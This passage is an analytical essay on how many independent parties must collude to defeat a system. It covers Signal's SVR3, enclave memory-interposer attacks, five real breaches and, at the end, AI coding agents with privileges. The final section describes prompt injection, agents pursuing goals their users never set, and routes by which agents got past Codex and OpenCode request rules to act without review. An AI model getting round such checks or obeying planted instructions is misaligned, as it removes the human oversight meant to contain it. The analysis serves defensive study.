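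By July 2024 Signal had given an initial version of the system to millions of users and was still deploying the full version. Signal planned to move over the data protected by the system's predecessor, SVR2, which uses a single trust domain. The machines discussed below are the ones Signal used in June 2024. The count for 2026 would change if Signal has since replaced them or stopped using one of the clouds.

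### One honest chip among several

*A Touch of Evil*, a 2017 paper by Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, describes Myst, a design that spreads trust across chip suppliers within one device. A hardware security module normally contains one maker's chip, and a back door in that chip would expose every key. Myst combines chips from several suppliers and splits key generation, decryption and signing among them, so the key stays secret as long as at least one chip is uncompromised.

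A device can generate an unpredictable random number even if only one of its chips is honest. Suppose three chips each generate a number from 0 to 10, and the device adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Two of the chips are rigged to generate 4 and 9, and their maker knows this. Those add up to 13, which leaves 2, but the honest chip's number is equally likely to be any of the eleven, so the final result is too. Each chip has to commit to its number before it receives the others, because a rigged chip that already had the honest chip's number could set its own to produce whatever result its maker wanted.

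If the chips come from three suppliers, a thief must compromise all three to steal the key. That assumes the suppliers are independent, but two brands of chip may come from the same factory or contain the same licensed design. Chips that work correctly also can't verify that a request is legitimate, so someone who takes over the computer that sends documents to the device can get all three to sign a false document without learning the key.

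### One company behind the whole system

SVR3 and Myst protect small secrets that no server needs to read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is harder to protect because it runs AI models on users' requests, and answering a request requires processing its contents. One server has to read the whole request, because splitting it among several suppliers and computing the answer jointly, though possible in principle, would be far too slow for a large model.

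Apple therefore tries to limit what that server can do unnoticed. A relay run by an outside company passes on the encrypted request and hides the sender's network address from Apple. The relay can't read the request, so the two companies would normally have to work together to find out who asked what, unless the request itself identifies the sender. Apple also publishes a log of the software that its servers may run, and a user's device refuses to send data to a server whose attested software isn't in the log. Apple would therefore have to publish a spying program before using it, which would give outside researchers a chance to find it. Apple also inspects the server hardware as it moves through the supply chain to catch swapped or altered parts.

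These measures make betrayal difficult for an employee acting alone, who would have to get a harmful program into a public log or get altered hardware past the inspectors. But if Apple's management decided to read requests, or a government forced it to, Apple could do so without any other company's agreement. It designs the chips, writes the server software, vouches for the servers and writes the software on the user's device that checks them. The log would make this risky to do secretly, but it can reveal only software that Apple puts in it, and Apple also controls the hardware that reports which software is running.

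### The attacks of 2025

Enclaves are supposed to make the chip maker and the cloud company depend on each other. Three attacks in autumn 2025 put this in doubt. All three use an *interposer*, a small piece of hardware that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on machines with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the machine | The key that signs SGX attestations |
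| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the machine | On SGX, protected memory and the attestation key; on both, the ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel's attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

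Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that WireTap, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University, extracts cryptographic keys from the traffic between processor and memory. Its interposer only reads this traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a $50 interposer that passes the checks at start-up and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, as its inventors told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven (2025) warns that maintenance staff at a data centre or a state surveillance programme could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

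The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they built the memory interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had already used an interposer to show that a machine's memory traffic reveals which addresses a program is using. That equipment cost about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, and companies that relied on enclaves often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive tools.

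WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches long enough can recognise repeated values and work out what some of them are. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte on servers. AMD's server chips have a similar weakness, and AMD's newest feature hides the encrypted text from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory connection.

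Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed off an attestation from one computer's Nvidia graphics processor as coming from another, and ran a chatbot's software unprotected while it passed the check for protected software. They did this without breaking Nvidia's encryption.

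The researchers also tested Secret, a blockchain that promises private transactions. Each of its *validators*, the computers that process transactions, held the same master key in an enclave. The researchers extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key. Secret's threshold was therefore one, however many validators it had, and each additional validator was another machine that an attacker could own.

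### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD replied that these attacks fall outside what they had promised to prevent. Intel pointed to its 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the third attack. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

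Intel offers an extra mode on some newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so machines already in data centres will keep the weakness until their owners replace them.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. But the makers' documents exclude physical access, and a customer who read them carefully would not have been misled. Asad and colleagues also think the attacks confirm the makers' decision to exclude it. They acknowledge, though, that the exclusion is awkward for customers, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. The customer then has to trust the company with the hardware while distrusting the hypervisor it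 runs.

Who is right depends on whom the customer fears. The makers' promise still gives some protection against a hacker who takes over the hypervisor from another country, since the hacker can't reach the memory modules. It also helps against a single dishonest employee of the cloud company, because TEE.fail requires someone to open the machine and someone to control its operating system, and a well-run cloud company gives those jobs to different people. The customer has no protection against the cloud company as a whole, which can now read the enclave without the chip maker's help.

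### Counting the conspirators against Signal's design

The attacks therefore lower the number of companies that would have to collude against SVR3. Connell and colleagues list the processors that Signal was using in June 2024:

| Trust domain | Processors | Who could read it if the enclave withstood physical attacks | Who could read it after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX in Azure | Intel Ice Lake | Microsoft with Intel | Microsoft |
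| AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud | AMD Milan | Google with AMD | Google |
| Nitro in AWS | Intel Skylake-SP or Cascade Lake | Amazon | Amazon |
| All three | | Five companies | Three companies |

Connell and colleagues list the AMD processors as "Rome or Milan", but only Milan supports SEV-SNP. The Azure machines belong to the generation that WireTap and Battering RAM affect. Amazon needs no partner in either case because it both designs Nitro and runs the machines. Connell and colleagues mention memory encryption only for Nitro enclaves on Amazon's Graviton chips, which Signal was considering but not yet using.

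Splitting trust among three companies still gives respectable protection, because no technician works in all their data centres. An attacker with interposers would have to get people into Microsoft, Google and Amazon buildings before users next rekeyed, and would then have to guess each user's PIN by trial and error. Guessing would take almost no time for a four-digit PIN but could be impractical for a long password.

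The security of the buildings matters less if an attacker can add his own machine. When Signal adds a server to a domain, an existing server checks the new server's attestation to confirm that it is running the same software, then sends it a full copy of the users' keys. This stops a dishonest Signal administrator from adding a server with altered software, provided that attestations are genuine. But an attacker could steal an Intel attestation key from a machine he keeps at home and use it to make a false server appear to be running Signal's software.

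Before the attacks, this route would have required four parties: an insider at Signal to introduce the false servers, Intel and AMD to sign the servers' attestations, and Amazon for the third domain. If nothing else about a new server is checked, stolen keys now remove the need for Intel and AMD, so the threshold would fall to two, the insider and Amazon. Physical security at Microsoft and Google would make no difference.

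Connell and colleagues describe a check of the newcomer's software but not of its location, though Signal or the cloud companies may apply other checks. The remedy would be to accept only specific machines known to be in the right data centres. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks began introducing such checks after TEE.fail, and Intel says that cloud companies can identify the machines they control. That check would return the threshold to three. Customers would then have to trust each cloud company to report truthfully which machines it owns, but they already trust it to guard those machines.

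### How separate the suppliers are

SVR3 uses three kinds of enclave, but two of them, on Azure and AWS, run on Intel processors. Amazon gives each Nitro enclave its own processor cores, which reduces the ways a flaw in an Intel processor could expose it, but a serious enough flaw might affect Azure and AWS together.

Intel and AMD also made similar compromises in their memory encryption, and one kind of device worked against both. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each affected both makers' products. So the chances of finding a flaw in Intel's enclaves and in AMD's were not independent, although the 1/512 calculation above assumed they were.

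The suppliers also share a government. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Signal all have their headquarters in the United States, whereas the officers who guard the internet's root key come from thirteen countries. Spreading a secret across three American companies therefore protects it much better against their employees than against the US government. American courts might not have the power to order all six companies to help expose the secret, and some of the companies would fight such an order.

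Signal itself could read users' backups without involving a cloud company or a chip maker. It writes the app, which handles the PIN and keeps a copy of the secret, so it could release a version that sent either of them to a server. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that SVR3 relies on the app being trustworthy. Signal publishes the source code so that outsiders can examine it, which makes a harmful version easier to discover but doesn't prevent Signal from releasing one on its own.

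## Breaches in which one attacker stood in for several approvers

On paper, defeating Signal's design would require several companies to collude, but an attacker who could add false servers might need fewer of them. Attackers have found similar shortcuts in other systems. In the five cases below, investigators, victims or bystanders have published enough to compare how many parties the design required with how many the attacker had to defeat.

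### Ronin: five signatures and one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which held their deposits on the Ethereum blockchain and released them when at least five of Ronin's nine validators signed a withdrawal. This meant that, in theory, a thief needed signatures from five different parties.

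On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Together they were worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker got in by tricking one Sky Mavis employee, then moved through the company's systems to its validators. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the attacker needed one more signature to reach the required five.

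In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, for help distributing free transactions. The DAO ran its own validator, and it added Sky Mavis to the list of those allowed to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list, so the attacker, who controlled Sky Mavis's systems, could still obtain the DAO's signature.

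Although releasing the money took five keys, the collusion threshold before the favour was only two organisations, because Sky Mavis and any one other operator could have released it together. The favour reduced the threshold to one. Sky Mavis could then have taken the deposits by itself, and so could anyone who broke into Sky Mavis.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days because Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. The company found out when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

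Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen to require five signatures because some validators fell behind or got stuck. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the requirement to eight of nine. That makes theft harder, but two stuck validators can now stop every withdrawal. If each validator were independently down 10% of the time, a 5-of-9 scheme would have enough validators to approve withdrawals 99.9% of the time, and an 8-of-9 scheme only 77%.

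Sky Mavis also blamed the small number of validators and planned to increase it to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators would help only if different organisations ran them. If Sky Mavis ran 51 validators out of 100 and withdrawals needed 51 signatures, an attacker could again get all the signatures he needed from one company.

### Bybit: three signers and one web page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large store of ether in a *cold wallet*, an account whose keys stay on offline devices. Moving money out of it required signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery* reports that on 21 February 2025 the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Their approvals gave thieves control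 of the wallet, and the thieves emptied it. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

The thieves altered Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application, which Bybit used to display each proposed transaction and collect the signatures. They didn't steal the executives' keys. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's account of how they got in. On 4 February, a Safe developer downloaded a malicious project, which gave the attackers control of the developer's laptop. They then hijacked the developer's active sessions with Safe's cloud provider, which let them avoid the additional login checks. Safe described the developer as "one of the very few personnel" with such a high level of access.

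Investigators from the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers planted code in Safe's cloud storage two days before the theft and that someone removed it two minutes afterwards (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The application worked normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers opened a transfer, the page displayed the transfer the signer expected but sent a different instruction to the signer's device.

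The attackers who stole $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025 defeated three signers by taking over one laptop at a supplier, Safe. Sygnia found altered code on all the signing machines, but it had come from Safe, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, and DL News reports that a second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, had suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices, which would have meant several separate break-ins.

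Three signatures protect better than one only if the signers might notice different things. Bybit's signers were all reading the same page, so a forgery good enough to fool one of them would probably fool the rest. Requiring all six signers would have added very little protection.

The device that holds a signer's key can also display some details of what it is signing. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details there. Checking might not have prevented the theft. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) compared how the real and false requests would have looked on typical wallets. Both consisted largely of long strings of characters that people can't read. The most important difference was one value giving the type of operation, and in January Bybit had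 approved a legitimate transaction of the same type as the false request.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computing the transaction's digital fingerprint on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the one on the signing device. An attacker would then have to subvert that computer as well as the web page. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. Signers could then read its requests, and no approval could hand over control of the wallet.

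They also suggest a service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Such a service could stop a theft like this one only if its signature were one of those required, because anyone with enough signatures can submit a transaction, as the attackers did at Bybit.

### Microsoft: one key for many organisations' mail

Ronin and Bybit lost money, which the companies could at least try to replace. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China stole mail from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, including about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that interviewed 20 organisations for it, including Microsoft.

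When someone signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, Microsoft issues a *token*, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Microsoft used one set of keys to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and another set, managed in a separate system, for companies and governments. Someone who stole a consumer key should have been able to read only consumers' mail.

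The intruders had a consumer signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It worked on government mail because Microsoft's software checked signatures incorrectly. Customers had asked for a single list of valid keys for the consumer and enterprise systems, and Microsoft provided one but did not properly update the software that used the list to tell the two kinds of key apart. The mail server therefore accepted a token signed with the consumer key as proof that the bearer was, for instance, the US commerce secretary. With the key and this flaw, the intruders could get into "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

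Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, but stopped altogether after a major outage in 2021 that was linked to this process. It had no alert to warn the responsible staff about old keys, so a key made in 2016 still opened mailboxes in 2023.

Whoever held the key could open the mailboxes alone, but nobody outside the group knows how many people or safeguards it had to defeat to get the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key during its creation. It found no evidence of an insider and considers one unlikely. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a *crash dump*, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024.

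The State Department, a Microsoft customer, caught the intruders. Microsoft ran the system but had not noticed them. The department had paid extra for a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access. The rule raised several alerts in June 2023. Few if any of the other victims had bought that log.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keys that each work for only one customer. A thief would then need 22 keys to read mail at 22 organisations, although stealing them wouldn't be much harder if Microsoft kept them all in the same place. The board also recommended recording every token in a database when it is issued, as Google does where it can, and rejecting any token that isn't in the database. A forger would then need a false database entry as well as the key. If different people controlled the key and the database, forging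 a token would take two insiders instead of one.

### XZ Utils: a helpful stranger

The attacker in the XZ Utils case got past the approver by becoming an approver too. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay. In a project like this, at least two people normally handle a change: a contributor writes it and a maintainer accepts it. The organisations that publish each version of Linux then decide whether to adopt the new release.

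In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful changes. The following year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had been struggling with his mental health and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan could accept changes and publish releases.

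In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release containing a hidden back door. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor the next month. He found it by investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, not by reviewing XZ. By then the release had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, but not the stable versions that most of their users run. Nobody has reported any theft or damage from it.

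Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, whether the name belonged to one person or a team, or who ran the accounts that complained. Those accounts held no keys and approved nothing, unlike the fictitious users in the earlier example who approve each other's payments. If they were false, their purpose was to make one tired volunteer believe that his users wanted a new maintainer. Once he made Jia Tan a maintainer, Jia Tan could both write and accept changes, so a harmful release needed only one person.

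Part of the back door was in the downloadable release but not in the public source code, so a volunteer who read the source could not have seen all of it. Google's practice of building programs from reviewed source would have left that part out. But by then Jia Tan's approval counted, and Jia Tan could have looked for a way to put that part into the source too.

### Bangladesh Bank: the checks at other banks

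In February 2016, attackers who had broken into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment orders worth a total of $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. They sent the orders through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to instruct one another. Banks commonly have one employee enter such an order and another approve it, but this does little against an intruder who can use both accounts. The attackers also installed software that hid the orders from the bank's staff and interfered with the printer that normally produced a paper record.

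The Federal Reserve in New York did not pay thirty of the orders, worth about $850 million, but it paid the other five. One was for $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. A bank handling the transfer queried it, reportedly because "foundation" was misspelt, and the money was returned. The other four put $81 million into accounts in Manila, and launderers moved much of it through casinos. Although the attackers had total control of the first bank's payment orders, they failed to get 91% of the money they requested.

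The Federal Reserve's staff in New York used their own computers, so the attackers could hide a record in Dhaka but not in New York. The attackers at Bybit, by contrast, controlled what every approver read. The Federal Reserve could also get into trouble for making a forbidden payment, which gave it a motive to stop one even if it looked acceptable in the customer's systems.

Luck did much to limit the loss, though. The Federal Reserve accepted five of the orders as genuine. It apparently held others because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" also appeared in an unrelated entry on a sanctions list. The thieves might have stolen much more if they had chosen a branch on another street.

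Involving several institutions also slowed the response. The attackers sent the orders just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, New York had closed for the weekend, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. The bank in Manila still released the money after Bangladesh Bank had asked it to stop the payments. A Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering, so the attackers seem to have had inside help there.

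### Where the missing parties went

| Case | Parties needed on paper | What the attacker had to defeat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Five of nine validators | One company, entered through one employee | About $625 million stolen |
| Bybit | Three signers | One supplier's web page, altered through one developer's laptop | About $1.5 billion stolen |
| Exchange Online | A separate sign-in for each mailbox | Whatever protected one key, and one software mistake | Mail stolen from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
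| XZ Utils | A contributor and a maintainer, then the publishers of each Linux version | One maintainer's trust | Back door in test versions, no known loss |
| Bangladesh Bank | The bank's own staff, then every bank that handled the money | The first bank completely, the others only in part | $81 million stolen out of $951 million |

An auditor could have found two of these weaknesses from records alone. Listing who could use each of Ronin's nine keys, rather than whose name was on each key, would have shown that Sky Mavis could use five. A dated list of Microsoft's active signing keys would have included one that was seven years old. Both the DAO's permission and the 2016 key stayed active after they were no longer needed because someone had to remember to cancel them. If both had expired automatically, the attackers would have needed another method.

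Shared sources of information are harder to find in a table of permissions. Bybit's table would correctly have listed three signers with three keys, but it wouldn't have shown that all three read the same web page. To find such a dependency, a company has to trace a request from start to finish and check where each approver learns what it contains. It could also occasionally send approvers a harmless false request to see whether anyone refuses it.

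False identities may be hardest to deal with in volunteer projects, where people often work under invented names and many would leave if asked for identification. Instead of checking identities, a project could require two long-standing maintainers to approve a release, but XZ had only one.

A master key, such as Microsoft's, differs from the other cases because it may be working as intended. A mail service needs a key to sign tokens. Its designers can limit how many mailboxes each key opens and for how long, but using more keys means more work and more chances of an outage.

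Several of these weaknesses came from fear of outages or from overwork. Sky Mavis set its threshold at five because validators got stuck, and borrowed the DAO's signature because it had too many users. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, and Collin needed help. ICANN let staff act for absent crypto officers during the pandemic under similar pressure, although it announced the decision in advance and no harm followed. A threshold calculated when a system is new can fall later because people are trying to keep the system running.

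The attackers at Ronin and Bybit don't appear to have asked any approver to join a crime, so nobody had a request to report. Evidence about how readily people collude is little help in understanding attackers like these. The number of separate things they have to break or fake matters more.

### How often separation works

These five cases don't show how often separation of duties works, because attacks that fail early rarely lead to a published investigation. A clerk who gives up on a theft because a payment needs a second signature leaves nothing to investigate. Estimating how often separation works would require counting attempts, including abandoned ones, against similar systems with and without it. The failure of 31 of the 35 payments at Bangladesh Bank doesn't give a success rate either, because they were all part of one attack and many may have failed for the same reason.

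The cases also do not show that independent approvers are easy to beat. At Ronin, the attacker used the five signatures available through Sky Mavis and did not need to approach the other four validators. Perhaps he could have defeated them too, but we know only that he had an easier route, which any thief would be expected to take.

The cases also skew towards thefts that the victims couldn't hide. Ronin's and Bybit's transactions are on public blockchains, where anyone can see that the money has gone. Mail can be copied without anything going missing, and the Exchange Online intrusion was discovered because one customer had paid for a log and read it. If other intruders have used a stolen key only against organisations without that log, their victims may still not know.

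## AI agents with privileges: how many parties their actions require

The clerks, engineers and signers in those breaches got their authority from an employer or a project. Organisations now also give authority to *AI agents*, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or changing files. Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but Jing (2026) points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that when an agent gets something wrong, it has already acted.

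### How an agent comes to hold authority

Suppose the hospital's engineer installs a coding agent to help maintain the archive's software. If the agent runs under the engineer's account, it can use the engineer's files and any database or cloud connection that the engineer has left logged in. It also gets a command line, which lets it do most of what the computer can do. Chen and colleagues, who studied three coding agents, found that a few general-purpose tools gave the agents a large part of their power, so a short list of tools can allow hundreds of actions. Many agents can also start helper agents, each with its own permissions, and pass work to them.

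An agent may have power over data it cannot read, for example if it can approve someone else's request for access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that checking permissions one at a time can miss this power, as well as the influence agents have through one another. An agent that may only write to a shared file can influence a second agent that reads the file and has the right to make payments. Delegating a task lets both agents influence each other, because the helper's answer may contain text that changes what the first agent does next. Parisel's theory maps which agents could influence which, but does not predict what they will do.

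An agent counts as a party because it holds authority and could misuse it. It may make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. This may change what the agent does, because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the page's contents as text. The agent may also pursue a goal that its user never set.

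Careful designers plan for the worst of these. Jing assumes that the agent is the adversary or that an attacker controls it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model obeys any planted instruction. In either case, only controls outside the model can limit the damage.

At the hospital, an agent in the engineer's account can start a decryption job without the engineer. The agent and the approver then form a minimal group, so the threshold is still two. If the approver gets tired of confirming jobs and lets the same agent confirm them from the approver's account, the agent can read the records alone, although the permission table still lists two people.

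### Counting the parties in three coding agents

Chen and colleagues examined Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and OpenCode from Anomaly. They listed 599 outcomes an organisation might want to control, such as reading a credentials file, deleting a file outside the project folder or releasing a new version of a program. They defined each outcome by its result rather than by a command, so an agent may reach it by any route. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working.

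The researchers read the products' source code and ran the operations on test systems with invented data. For each of 13 configurations, they looked for the smallest group that could bring about each outcome, counting the agent, the user and any AI reviewer as parties. They then counted how many of the 599 outcomes each configuration makes possible and averaged the number of parties those outcomes need. In the paper's banking example, a case handler who can't make payments can't compensate a client. Giving the handler payment access increases the number of possible outcomes. Requiring a colleague to approve the payment then raises the average number of parties without changing the number of possible outcomes.

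| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One party is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
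| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit with AI review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan with AI review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex has two approval modes. In one the user reviews risky requests, and in the other an AI reviewer called the Guardian does. Both give the same counts. The agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and needs the reviewer for another 279, so the average is

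(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467.

Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597. Its main effect is that the agent no longer needs anyone's approval, so it can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, compared with 53% of them in the approval modes.

OpenCode's Plan mode, which is for planning work before carrying it out, stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor. But the agent can still change the same files from its command line, so Plan mode permits the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and each requires only one party. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which leaves only 76 outcomes.

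In Gemini CLI's Default mode, the user must confirm 473 of the 552 possible outcomes. Switching on an AI reviewer adds a third party to all 473, and a second party to 68 of the 79 that the agent could previously bring about alone. The other 11 finish before the reviewer sees them. The average rises from 1.857 to

(11 × 1 + 68 × 2 + 473 × 3) ÷ 552 = 2.837,

and the agent can still do everything it could do before, provided that the others agree.

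The averages can be misleading. Gemini CLI's Plan mode has a lower average than its Default mode, but it is much more restrictive because it makes most outcomes impossible. Chen and colleagues also gave every outcome the same weight, so clearing a terminal window counts as much as reading a credentials file. A hospital choosing a configuration would therefore have to look up the specific outcomes it fears. Even with an average of 2.837, reading a patient's record could be one of the 11 outcomes that require only one party.

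The counts apply only to the product versions whose source code the researchers obtained in August 2026. They could be too high if the researchers missed a route.

### Copying authority and dividing it

Chen and colleagues also scored each party. For each outcome, they took the smallest minimal group that includes the party. The party earns 1 if it can act alone, ½ if the group has two members, ⅓ if it has three, and nothing if it can't contribute. The party's score is its total divided by 599. In Codex's approval modes, the agent's score is

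(318 × 1 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 457.5 ÷ 599 = 0.764.

In Full Access it is 1. A user who approves requests but does nothing else earns only the 279 halves, which comes to 0.233.

An agent's score doesn't fall when another agent gets the same permissions. If the Codex agent starts a helper with the same permissions, both agents score 0.764. Chen and colleagues call this *replication* of authority, as opposed to *separation*, where a second party, such as a reviewer, must agree to an action. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, the agent scores 0.916, but its score drops to 0.468 when an AI reviewer has to agree to nearly everything it does.

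Both changes add an AI system, so a diagram of the agents may not show which one a company has made. OpenCode has a helper, Explore, whose job is to look through a project's code. It scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it has the same command line and can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini CLI has helpers with less power. Investigator, which can only read certain things, scores 0.115, and another helper, which answers questions about the program, scores zero.

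Giving more agents the same authority doesn't change how many parties an outcome requires, but it creates more groups that can bring it about. Suppose a Codex agent in an approval mode has nine helpers with the same permissions. Any one of the ten could then bring about each of the 318 outcomes that need one party. If each agent has a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all go wrong together or not at all, the chance is still 5%. For ten copies of one model, it is probably somewhere in between.

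A reviewer can also hold copied authority. Codex's Guardian approves the 279 outcomes that need review, but it also has its own command line. Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about 134 other outcomes alone, so its score is (279 × ½ + 134) ÷ 599 = 0.457, almost twice that of a human approver. Of the 134 outcomes, 104 are reads. OpenAI configured the Guardian as "read-only", but that setting restricts only changes to files, so the Guardian could still alter other things, such as an unfinished database transaction on an already open connection.

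Even a strict read-only setting wouldn't make the Guardian harmless to a hospital, because reading alone can compromise the secrecy of records. Replacing a human approver with the Guardian adds another party that can read them.

### Checking requests and limiting what they can reach

A control changes these counts only if it changes the minimal groups. It can do so by closing every route to an outcome, as Gemini CLI's Plan mode often does, or by requiring another party on every route that a smaller group could use. OpenCode's Plan mode doesn't do either of these.

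Chen and colleagues distinguish rules that inspect a request from boundaries that limit what any request can reach. A rule might send every command that deletes files to a reviewer. A *sandbox* is a boundary, a restricted area that the operating system enforces around a running program, whatever commands the program gives. Codex uses both. The researchers found ways around some of its request rules, so the agent could delete files inside the project folder without review. The sandbox still prevented it from deleting files outside the folder on its own.

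OpenCode asks the user before an agent touches certain outside files, but it doesn't sandbox the command line. Once the agent got past the request rule, it no longer needed the user's approval. The counts in the table already account for these routes. The researchers reported the routes privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September 2026, and noted that reporting them didn't mean the makers had confirmed them.

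Jing divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, an executor carries out allowed actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so its decision doesn't depend on which AI model proposed the action. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes a similar split, also with non-AI programs enforcing the structural rules.

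The test had 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so Jing measured attack success on the other 117:

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 115 | 98.3% |
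| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
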